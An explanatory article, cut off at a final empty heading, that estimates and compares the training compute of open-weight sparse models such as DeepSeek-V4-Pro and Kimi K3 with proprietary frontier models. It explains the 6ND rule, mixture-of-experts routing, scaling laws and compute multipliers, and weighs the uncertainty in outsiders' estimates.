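# Comparing open-weight sparse models with proprietary frontier models on effective compute

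## What effective compute measures and which models are compared

Effective compute measures how many arithmetic operations went into training an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used them. Researchers use it to compare models from different laboratories and years. A better training method gets more out of each operation, so two models can be about equally capable even though one took several times more operations to train.

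In 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, two large language models that anyone can download. Both apparently took much less compute to train than the best models that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to, yet they score close to those models on many tests. Effective compute is a way to estimate how much of the difference in compute better methods can explain.

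### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's parameters, also called its weights. Training runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

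Most of this work has so far happened in pretraining, when the model trains on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. Developers usually score the model at this stage by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical training sequence. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, then briefly trained it to handle longer texts. Post-training, which came afterwards, consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 1.5 million example prompts and responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and its parameters are adjusted to make answers with a high reward score more likely. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek counts for this training, and post-training took about 5,000.

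One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's raw compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. Totals are large enough to need shorthand: 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb behind most estimates of raw compute. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going back through the network, at about twice that cost, so another 4. With N for the parameters in use and D for the number of training tokens:

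raw compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule omits the compute for one part of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. That compute grows with the length of the text. It was small for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues trained on, but it should be rechecked for models that take in a million tokens.

### How a mixture-of-experts model routes a token

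In a dense model every parameter works on every token, so N is the size of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, or sparse model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so N is smaller than the full model. All the open-weight models compared here are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers in which an attention part alternates with a feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Nobody assigns a subject to an expert, and any specialisation develops in training.

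In DeepSeek-V3, each token reaches the layer as a vector (a list of numbers), and every expert has a vector of its own. The router multiplies the token's vector with each expert's vector and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is that expert's affinity score. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores out of 256, and the other 248 don't run for that token. It then divides each of the eight scores by their sum to get weights that add up to one, which are used to combine the eight experts' outputs. The layer also adds the output of a shared expert, which runs for every token. For example, if there were four experts with affinities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the router kept two, the first expert's output would get a weight of 0.8/1.4, or 0.57, and the second's a weight of 0.43.

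Without balancing, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score and uses it only to select experts. After every training step, the correction decreases for experts that received too many tokens and increases for those that received too few.

A sparse model therefore has both a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which is the number it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Training compute scales with the active count, which is the N in the rule above. The sparsity ratio is total divided by active parameters, about 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Some developers calculate sparsity from experts instead. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives a sparsity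 of 48 because the model uses 8 of its 384 experts, but the model's ratio of total to active parameters is about 32.

### The scaling law and compute-optimal training

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because 6 × N × D has to stay the same. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and the training text from 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

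L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, N, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^b is the penalty for a limited number of training tokens, D, and it shrinks as the training text grows. A, B, a and b are constants that have to be estimated from experiments. Both penalties shrink more slowly as N and D increase, so each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

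Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest loss that the budget allows. Substituting D = C/(6N) for a budget C and minimising the loss gives the condition aA/N^a = bB/D^b. At this optimum, a one per cent increase in parameters would reduce the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in tokens. If a model is too large for its budget, it is trained on too little text, while a model that is too small has too few parameters to make full use of its training text.

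The three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried all led to nearly the same advice, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. (The 6ND rule gives 5.9e23 FLOP for Chinchilla, close to the 5.76e23 that they quote for Gopher.) Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

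The formula's constants are estimates, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the original data to re-examine the fit and its confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues also worked with dense models, which have only one parameter count to use as N. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one on far more text because it is cheaper to run. This is called overtraining, and it takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given loss.

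### The compute multiplier and effective compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same number of operations, so compute alone cannot tell how good a model will be. The rest lies in the training recipe: the architecture, the data, the training algorithm and the split between model size and text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the effect of a better recipe with a graph in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*. Training compute runs along the horizontal axis and capability up the vertical one, and each recipe traces a rising curve. A better recipe reaches every level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. The size of the leftward shift, expressed as a factor, is the compute multiplier: how many times more FLOP a stated reference recipe would need to reach the same result. From this follows the definition of the larger quantity:

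effective compute = compute multiplier × raw compute

Suppose recipe A needs 3e24 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0, and recipe B needs only 1e24. Recipe B then has a compute multiplier of 3 relative to A. The model trained with recipe B has a raw compute of 1e24 FLOP and an effective compute of 3e24, because its developer would have needed 3e24 FLOP to reach the same loss with recipe A. If the developer doubles the raw compute to 2e24 and the multiplier stays at 3, effective compute rises to 6e24.

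The multiplier compares two recipes, so it can change a great deal with the choice of reference. If an older recipe would have needed 1e25 FLOP to reach the same loss, recipe B has a multiplier of 10 relative to it, and the same training run has an effective compute of 1e25. This figure and the one for the original reference are both correct, but they are in different units, so their ratio is meaningless. In a real example of how the reference matters, the Kimi Team found that its chosen level of sparsity reduced FLOP by a factor of 1.69 relative to one less sparse design and only 1.15 relative to another.

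The effective compute multiplier also depends on how performance is measured. DeepSeek compared the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with eleven times as many active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 had a slightly worse loss on a standard collection of text (0.548 against 0.542). It scored much higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (64.4 against 52.8), and on MATH, a set of competition problems (61.6 against 49.0), though it trailed on some tests of reading comprehension. A multiplier computed from the loss would therefore be smaller than one computed from the MATH score. The two models learned from different text, which probably accounts for part of this difference, but a more controlled experiment in the same report also found that test scores can improve when loss does not. DeepSeek trained a small sparse model twice on the same data, the second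 time with an added task of predicting further ahead than the next token. The loss was 0.729 both times, but the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 20.7 to 26.8.

A multiplier can also change with the amount of compute. If the better recipe's curve in the graph is steeper, its advantage grows with the compute budget, which is called a scale-dependent gain. Epoch AI's example comes from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer's multiplier was 6.3 at 1e15 FLOP and 26 at 3e16. Extending the lines to 1e23 FLOP, near the scale of real models, produces a total gain of more than 20,000, but the LSTM experiments stopped short of 1e17, and Epoch AI regards an extrapolation of that length as heroic. A multiplier measured in small experiments may not hold for a large training run.

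Developers seldom state all of this. When Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, it reported an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. This is a compute multiplier relative to Kimi K2, but Kimi did not specify the metric or the scale at which it applies.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Hernandez and Brown, measured how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen. It found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The paper then multiplied the efficiency gain up to 2018, a factor of 25, by the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. It called this calculation speculative. It also noted that if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes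 through the data instead of 90, the accuracy would have been almost the same, but the factor of 44 would have been 30. In 2024, Epoch AI applied the method to language models, using data on 231 of them, and defined effective compute as the increase in scale that would have matched a given performance without any innovation. Its estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months became a common reference point. The study covers only pretraining, and its data could not reliably separate the contributions of individual innovations.

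### The models

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so others can download the model and run it on their own machines. The training data usually stays private, and the licence may set conditions; Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence of its own. A proprietary model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The distinction matters for compute estimates because anyone can inspect the size and architecture of an open-weight model.

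| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 16 of 896 |
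| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |
| Gemini 4 | Google | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |

The developers published the figures for the open-weight models in the two technical reports already named, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and in Kimi's model card for K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists the same size and expert counts for K3, whose weights became public on 26 July 2026. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 does, but its ratio of total to active parameters is lower because a larger share of its parameters is outside the routed experts and is used for every token.

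How close these models are to proprietary ones depends on the date and the test. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier, represented by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about three to six months on reasoning. Moonshot tested K3 against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary models of mid-2026, and acknowledged that it trailed both overall. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the three models scored within two points of one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.5 and Claude Fable 5 53.3. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released the stronger models in the table, so K3's near-parity with the mid-2026 models does not carry over to them.

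The empty cells are the harder problem, because the 6ND rule requires both an active parameter count and a number of training tokens. The proprietary models may well be sparse too, in which case both sides would share the advantage of sparsity. Outsiders have tried to infer model sizes from behaviour. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from how many facts a model can recall. Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5 both have about 1 trillion parameters, but the estimates are 682 billion for K2 and 1.4 trillion for K2.5. The method also estimates total parameters, whereas training compute depends on active parameters, and the total is a poor guide to the active count in a sparse model of unknown design.

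## Estimating the raw training compute of each model

The raw training compute of an open-weight model can be estimated with the 6ND rule, since the active parameter count (N) is public and the developer's report usually gives the number of training tokens (D). DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. *Kimi K2* gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0e24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 9.7e24 FLOP, roughly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of training tokens.

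Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a useful comparison because it is dense and well documented. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8e25 FLOP. V4-Pro used a quarter of that compute to train on twice as many tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Raw compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 |
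| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | – | 6.3e23 per trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (dense) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 |

Kimi K3 lacks a token count. The model card from Kimi lists layers, attention heads and experts but no number of training tokens, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a summary of Moonshot's 47-page report, mentions none either. K3's compute therefore has to stay a function of D:

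raw compute of K3 ≈ 6.25e11 × D

If Moonshot trained K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, the training compute would be 9.7e24 FLOP, the same as for V4-Pro. It would be 2.1e25 FLOP with V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and 3.1e25 with 50 trillion. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would have required about 61 trillion tokens. The low end looks unlikely because, according to the summary, Moonshot argues in its report that open-weight developers have neglected larger models and more data, so it probably used more training data for K3 than for K2. A range of 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP seems reasonable.

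Token counts can also mislead when a developer builds one model on another. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8e24 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for K2, although the two have the same architecture. Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pretraining for roughly another 15 trillion tokens, so an estimate based only on the new tokens would miss about half of the compute.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3 against its chip-hours

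DeepSeek also published how long it used its hardware, which permits a second estimate that needs neither parameters nor tokens:

raw compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of FLOP the chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

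DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or 9.6e9 chip-seconds. An H800 peaks at about 9.9e14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the multiplications. If the chips averaged 30 to 45 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the run used between 2.8e24 and 4.3e24 FLOP, a range that includes the 6ND figure of 3.3e24.

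Running the calculation backwards to find the utilisation implied by the 6ND figure is more informative. Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by 9.6e9 chip-seconds gives 3.4e14 FLOP per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak and 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Both are believable for a sparse model, because its experts sit on different chips and tokens must constantly move between them. If all 671 billion parameters had been used for every token, each chip would have needed 6.2e15 FLOP per second, three times its 8-bit peak. The check therefore rules out the most common mistake in such estimates, using total parameters for N.

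Anyone who downloads the weights can verify the active parameter count, but the token count and chip-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. A developer that wanted to hide compute could understate both together, so comparing them can't show that DeepSeek reported truthfully.

### What 6ND leaves out

The largest omission in recent models is attention over long texts. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives the operation counts for the two kinds of attention layer in K3. Of the 93 layers, 24 use full attention. The other 69 compress the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so their work per token does not depend on the length of the text.

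Their formulas show roughly how large the correction is. Suppose each of K3's 96 attention heads uses vectors of 128 numbers, a standard size. In a text of L tokens, each token attends to L/2 tokens on average, so the 24 full-attention layers add about 590,000 × L FLOP per token in the forward pass. The parameters require 2 × 104.2e9, or 2.1e11, FLOP per token. Attention therefore adds 2 per cent at 8,192 tokens and 19 per cent at 65,536. At K3's maximum of about a million tokens, it requires three times as much compute as the parameters. If all 93 layers used full attention, it would require more than eleven times as much. The other 69 layers add less than one per cent at any length.

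How much this raises the total depends on how much text the developer trained on at each sequence length. *DeepSeek-V4* describes extending sequences from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. For V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, DeepSeek used dense attention for the first trillion of 32 trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention at a length of 64,000, so most of the training seems to have run on sequences at least that long. V4-Pro followed the same plan with a longer dense stage. In sparse attention, each token attends only to a selection of compressed entries from earlier in the text. A rough calculation from the published layer and head sizes suggests that, at 64,000 tokens, sparse attention adds about a sixth to the compute from the parameters, which would raise V4-Pro's total from 9.7e24 to about 1.1e25.

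Smaller corrections partly cancel. Both DeepSeek models have an additional module that predicts one token further ahead. It adds roughly one layer to the other 61 and uses the output layer a second time, which raises compute by a few per cent. The table that turns each incoming token into a vector needs no multiplication, so counting its parameters makes the estimate too high. In V4-Pro it holds about 0.9 billion parameters, so if DeepSeek includes it in the 49 billion, the 6ND figure is 2 per cent too high. K3's image encoder has 401 million parameters and hardly changes the estimate.

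Chips also repeat some work, because DeepSeek saves memory by discarding many intermediate results and recomputing them when it adjusts the parameters. Estimators usually leave this recomputation out because it doesn't improve the model. V4's loss also jumped suddenly at times during training. After a jump, the system returned to a slightly earlier state and for a while chose experts using older parameters. Training in this mode took about 20 per cent longer, but DeepSeek considers the overall overhead negligible because the mode ran only after a jump.

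Post-training used to be negligible too, taking 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all. Moonshot trained nine such specialists for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model can run programs, across training and evaluation. Epoch AI estimates 4.2e24 FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before answering. That is 40 per cent more than the 6ND figure for K2's pretraining. Much of the difference is presumably reinforcement learning, which needs to be estimated separately.

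### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

Raw compute covers one successful training run and excludes the experiments that led to the recipe, the abandoned runs and the staff's work. The best-known misunderstanding about DeepSeek came from treating the cost of one training run as the full cost of developing the model.

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It added that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the figure spread widely without that qualification. Many commentators took it for the whole cost of developing V3 or R1 and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending each year on data centres, research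 and staff. On 27 January Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value.

The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek V3 is what someone might pay in chip rental to repeat the training run using the finished method. It is not what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. Buying the training cluster's 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, before salaries, data, and failed attempts.

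The figure is sound for that narrower purpose if the comparison uses the same accounting. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour, 11 times as much as V3. Llama also took 11 to 12 times as many FLOP. DeepSeek therefore paid about as much per operation as Meta, and nearly all of its saving came from needing fewer operations.

### Methods for models whose developers disclose nothing

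Outsiders have four ways to estimate the compute of a proprietary model, and each later one in this order needs more assumptions.

A statement from the developer is the most reliable source for a model's training compute, but such statements are rare for frontier models. Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by confidence. It gives its highest label, Confident, to its compute figures for the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (4.0e24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9e24 FLOP). The gpt-oss-120b figure does not indicate the size of OpenAI's proprietary models.

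If the hardware is known, the chip-hour formula gives an estimate without any details of the model. For example, 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for 70 days use 860,000 chip-hours, and at 40 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak they perform about 2.8e24 FLOP. Training speed also depends on the model's design. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a sparse model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, states that a gating operation added to keep training stable reduced throughput by about 5 per cent.

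An outsider usually knows only how many chips a company had around the time of the training run. They have to guess whether the run used all of those chips or half, whether it lasted two months or four, whether utilisation was 30 or 50 per cent, and whether it used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' peak throughput. The highest estimate these guesses allow is about 13 times the lowest.

Spending is less direct evidence of training compute. Epoch AI has compared the compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the cost of their final training runs, which it calculated by converting FLOP to dollars. It matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later, because a company spends most of a model's research compute months before the release. Estimating FLOP from spending requires the same assumptions about timing and price, as well as a guess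 at what share of the money went to the final run.

The price of a FLOP alone is a large source of error when estimating compute from spending. At DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour, a dollar bought about 6e17 FLOP of V3's pretraining. A newer Nvidia GB300 chip at $3.30 an hour, running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of its peak, delivers about 2.2e18 FLOP per dollar. Half a billion dollars would pay for a run of 3e26 FLOP at the older price per FLOP and 1.1e27 at the newer one.

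The fourth method infers the number of active parameters from the model's price and speed, which customers can observe. Applying 6ND also requires a guess at the number of training tokens.

### Guesses from price and speed

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, has produced the most explicit estimates of this kind. He guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has about 650 billion active parameters and the larger Claude Mythos 5 about 1.3 trillion, which would be 13 and 27 times V4-Pro's 49 billion. He derived these sizes from assumptions about hardware and used prices as a check, though people often describe the estimates as inferences from price.

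The argument for Mythos 5 starts with roughly 200,000 H100 chips, or an equivalent number of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, in late 2025. Three months at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak yield about 1.3e27 FLOP. Nesov assumes that Anthropic used this compute optimally and that the optimum for a moderately sparse model is about 120 tokens per active parameter. With D = 120N, the rule becomes

1.3e27 = 6 × N × 120N = 720 × N²

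which gives N = 1.3 trillion. For Opus 4.8 he assumes that Anthropic is still using the pretrained model behind Opus 4, from late 2024, when it had about 50,000 H100s for the purpose. That is a quarter of the compute, about 3e26 FLOP, and since the optimal size grows with the square root of compute, the model comes out half as large.

Nesov then checks his guesses of model size against Anthropic's prices. A model performs 2 FLOP per active parameter to read each prompt token, so Mythos 5 needs 2.6e18 FLOP to read a million tokens. A GB300 with an 8-bit peak of 5e15 FLOP per second and 60 per cent utilisation does this in 0.24 hours, which costs $0.79. Anthropic charges $10. For Opus 4.8 on Trainium 2, the cost is $0.57 and the price is $5. Tokens that the model writes cost more because the chips have to read the model's weights and the stored conversation from memory repeatedly. Nesov estimates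 that they cost 16 times as much as prompt tokens. With a typical mix of use, his model sizes imply that Anthropic keeps 83 to 84 per cent of its revenue from Opus 4.8 after the cost of running the model, and 88 to 89 per cent for Mythos 5. Industry analysts have estimated margins of over 80 per cent for Opus 4.8 and over 85 per cent for Anthropic's API as a whole.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nesov also calculated a margin of 87 to 89 per cent for an Opus with 400 billion active parameters, which fits the analysts' statements just as well. When the margin is high, a large change in model size moves it by only a few points. A margin of "over 80 per cent" also puts only an upper limit on the cost, so it can rule out a much larger model but not a smaller one.

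The margins are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI made about $6 billion in revenue from what it calls the GPT-5 bundle and spent about $4 billion on running it, for a gross margin of around 30 per cent. That figure covers a range of products, so it isn't the margin on one model's list price. At a given price, a 30 per cent margin implies a cost nearly five times as high as an 85 per cent margin does, and the inferred number of active parameters differs by the same factor. Companies also don't set prices by cost alone. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, while the cost ratio in Nesov's model is 16.

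The history of Opus gives other reasons to doubt that Opus 4.8 descends from the 2024 run. Anthropic cut the price from $15 to $5 per million input tokens between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and the newer model was also faster, which suggests it was smaller. Nesov attributes both changes to the arrival of better Trainium systems. Anthropic also changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which would normally mean a new pretraining run. Nesov replies that a developer can adapt a model to a new tokenizer by retraining a few layers, and that the unchanged price suggests a model of similar shape even if it was new. These explanations are possible, but the claim still has no direct support.

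Opus reportedly runs at about 120 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud service. From this speed, one commentator reached a very different estimate of only 50 to 100 billion active parameters and 0.8 to 1.6 trillion in total. But the chips have to read the weights from memory to write each token, and when they serve many customers at once, the different tokens need nearly all of the experts. Speed is therefore better evidence of total parameters than of active ones, though it also depends on the hardware. A Trainium 2 Ultra system takes 33 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so it can write about 90 tokens per second if the model produces three in each pass. The limit approaches 180 for shorter conversations, which fill less of the memory. A speed of 120 is thus compatible with the 3 trillion total parameters that Nesov assumes for Opus, and also with a much smaller model.

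The assumption about training text is perhaps the weakest. At 120 tokens per active parameter, Mythos 5 would have trained on 156 trillion tokens and Opus on 78 trillion, compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. Anthropic may have that much text, or may have repeated what it had, but nobody outside the company knows. Anthropic may also have overtrained a smaller model. At 480 tokens per parameter, the same 1.3e27 FLOP would produce a model with 670 billion active parameters, half of Nesov's figure.

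This sort of reasoning has been tested once. Before Moonshot published K3's active parameter count, Nesov estimated it at about 65 billion from the total and the number of experts. The actual figure was 104 billion, because the experts that run for every token turned out to be very large. His estimate was off by a factor of 1.6 even though K3's total size and expert counts were already public, and he had neither for Opus or Mythos.

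### How wide the uncertainty is

Epoch AI publishes compute figures for some older frontier models but not for newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. It gives 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.3e25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both labelled Likely, and 6.6e25 for GPT-5 and 5.0e26 for xAI's Grok 4, both labelled Speculative. Each label corresponds to a 90 per cent interval, which extends by a factor of about 3 in either direction for Confident, 10 for Likely and 31 for Speculative. The interval for GPT-5 therefore runs from about 2e24 to 2e27 FLOP. Its ends needn't be taken literally, since the labels are broad categories and the lower end would put GPT-5 below DeepSeek-V3. Release dates are a poor guide to compute, since GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 but, going by the central figures, apparently used less than a seventh as much.

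The ranges below combine the corrections and disagreements described above. The ranges for the open-weight models and the two Claude models are judgements without a formal statistical basis.

| Model | Central figure (FLOP) | Rough range | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 3.0e24 to 4.0e24 | attention, trust in reported figures |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0e24 | 2.8e24 to 3.6e24 | attention, trust in reported figures |
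| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.1e25 | 1.0e25 to 1.4e25 | long texts, post-training |
| Kimi K3 | 2e25 | 1e25 to 3e25 | number of tokens |
| GPT-5 | 6.6e25 | 2e24 to 2e27 | nearly everything |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3e26 (Nesov) | 1e25 to 5e26 | active parameters, tokens, age of the pretrained model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3e27 (Nesov) | 3e26 to 2e27 | number of chips, duration, number format |

The low estimate for Opus combines 50 billion active parameters, the smallest guess based on its speed, with V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. The high estimate assumes Nesov's 50,000 chips, a four-month run and 50 per cent utilisation. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have no figure in the table because not even a contested one is available.

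To compare effective compute, we first divide one of the lower rows by one of the upper ones, and almost all of the error in the result comes from the row with the wider range. On these figures, Opus 4.8 took between 0.7 and 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro. If DeepSeek published an exact total of 1.1e25, the range would narrow only to between 0.9 and 45. It would narrow far more if Anthropic disclosed the token count and active parameter count for Opus 4.8.

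## Converting sparsity into a compute multiplier

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each use less than 4 per cent of their parameters on each token. The compute multiplier for sparsity is how many times more FLOP a dense model would need to reach the same loss. Experiments on small models put it at about 3 when a model uses one expert in 8 and about 6 when it uses one in 32. Estimates from other experiments range from 1.4 to 7, mostly because the experiments hold different variables constant.

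### Why idle parameters help

A model with more parameters can store more of what it learns from its training text. In a dense model, each added parameter also adds FLOP for every token. Suppose a developer replaces one feed-forward layer with eight experts of the same size, and the router picks one of them for each token. The layer now has eight times as many parameters, but the FLOP per token hardly change, because the router adds only a small calculation. The seven experts not used for one token process other tokens, so all eight learn over a batch of millions of tokens.

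An idle parameter contributes less to a model's performance than an active one, because only the experts a token reaches help process it. Each expert also trains on only part of the text. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the average expert trains on about 470 billion. This helps explain why sparse models do best with more training text per active parameter than dense models do.

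### Experiments at equal compute

The clearest measurements come from Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study by researchers at Apple and MIT. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use:

S = (E − K) / E

If a layer has E experts and each token uses K of them, its sparsity is (E − K)/E. A layer that uses one expert in 32 therefore has a sparsity of 31/32, or 97 per cent. The researchers trained models at seven levels of sparsity, from 0 (dense) to 98 per cent, on five compute budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. At each budget and level of sparsity they tried several model sizes, training smaller models on more tokens to keep total compute the same. Loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point is at the compute-optimal size.

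At every budget, the lowest achievable loss fell as sparsity rose. The optimal model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. The table gives the optimal sizes at 1e21 FLOP, with token counts calculated from the 6ND rule.

| Sparsity | Best total parameters | Best active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 57 billion | 20 |
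| 50% | 4.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 69 billion | 29 |
| 75% | 6.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 93 billion | 51 |
| 90% | 12.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 111 billion | 74 |
| 95% | 21.2 billion | 1.3 billion | 128 billion | 99 |

The optimal ratio for the dense model is 20 tokens per parameter. At 95 per cent sparsity the optimum is five times higher, so a token count that would be excessive for a dense model can be optimal for a sparse one.

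More sparsity always helped in these experiments only because total size could grow. When Abnar and colleagues held total parameters fixed, more sparsity reduced active parameters without adding capacity, and beyond some point the loss rose. For models below about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best at most budgets. The paper's main text says the best sparsity at a fixed size rises with the budget, but its appendix says it falls. The appendix is more plausible because a larger budget lets a model of a given size make good use of more active parameters.

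### Reading the multiplier from the results

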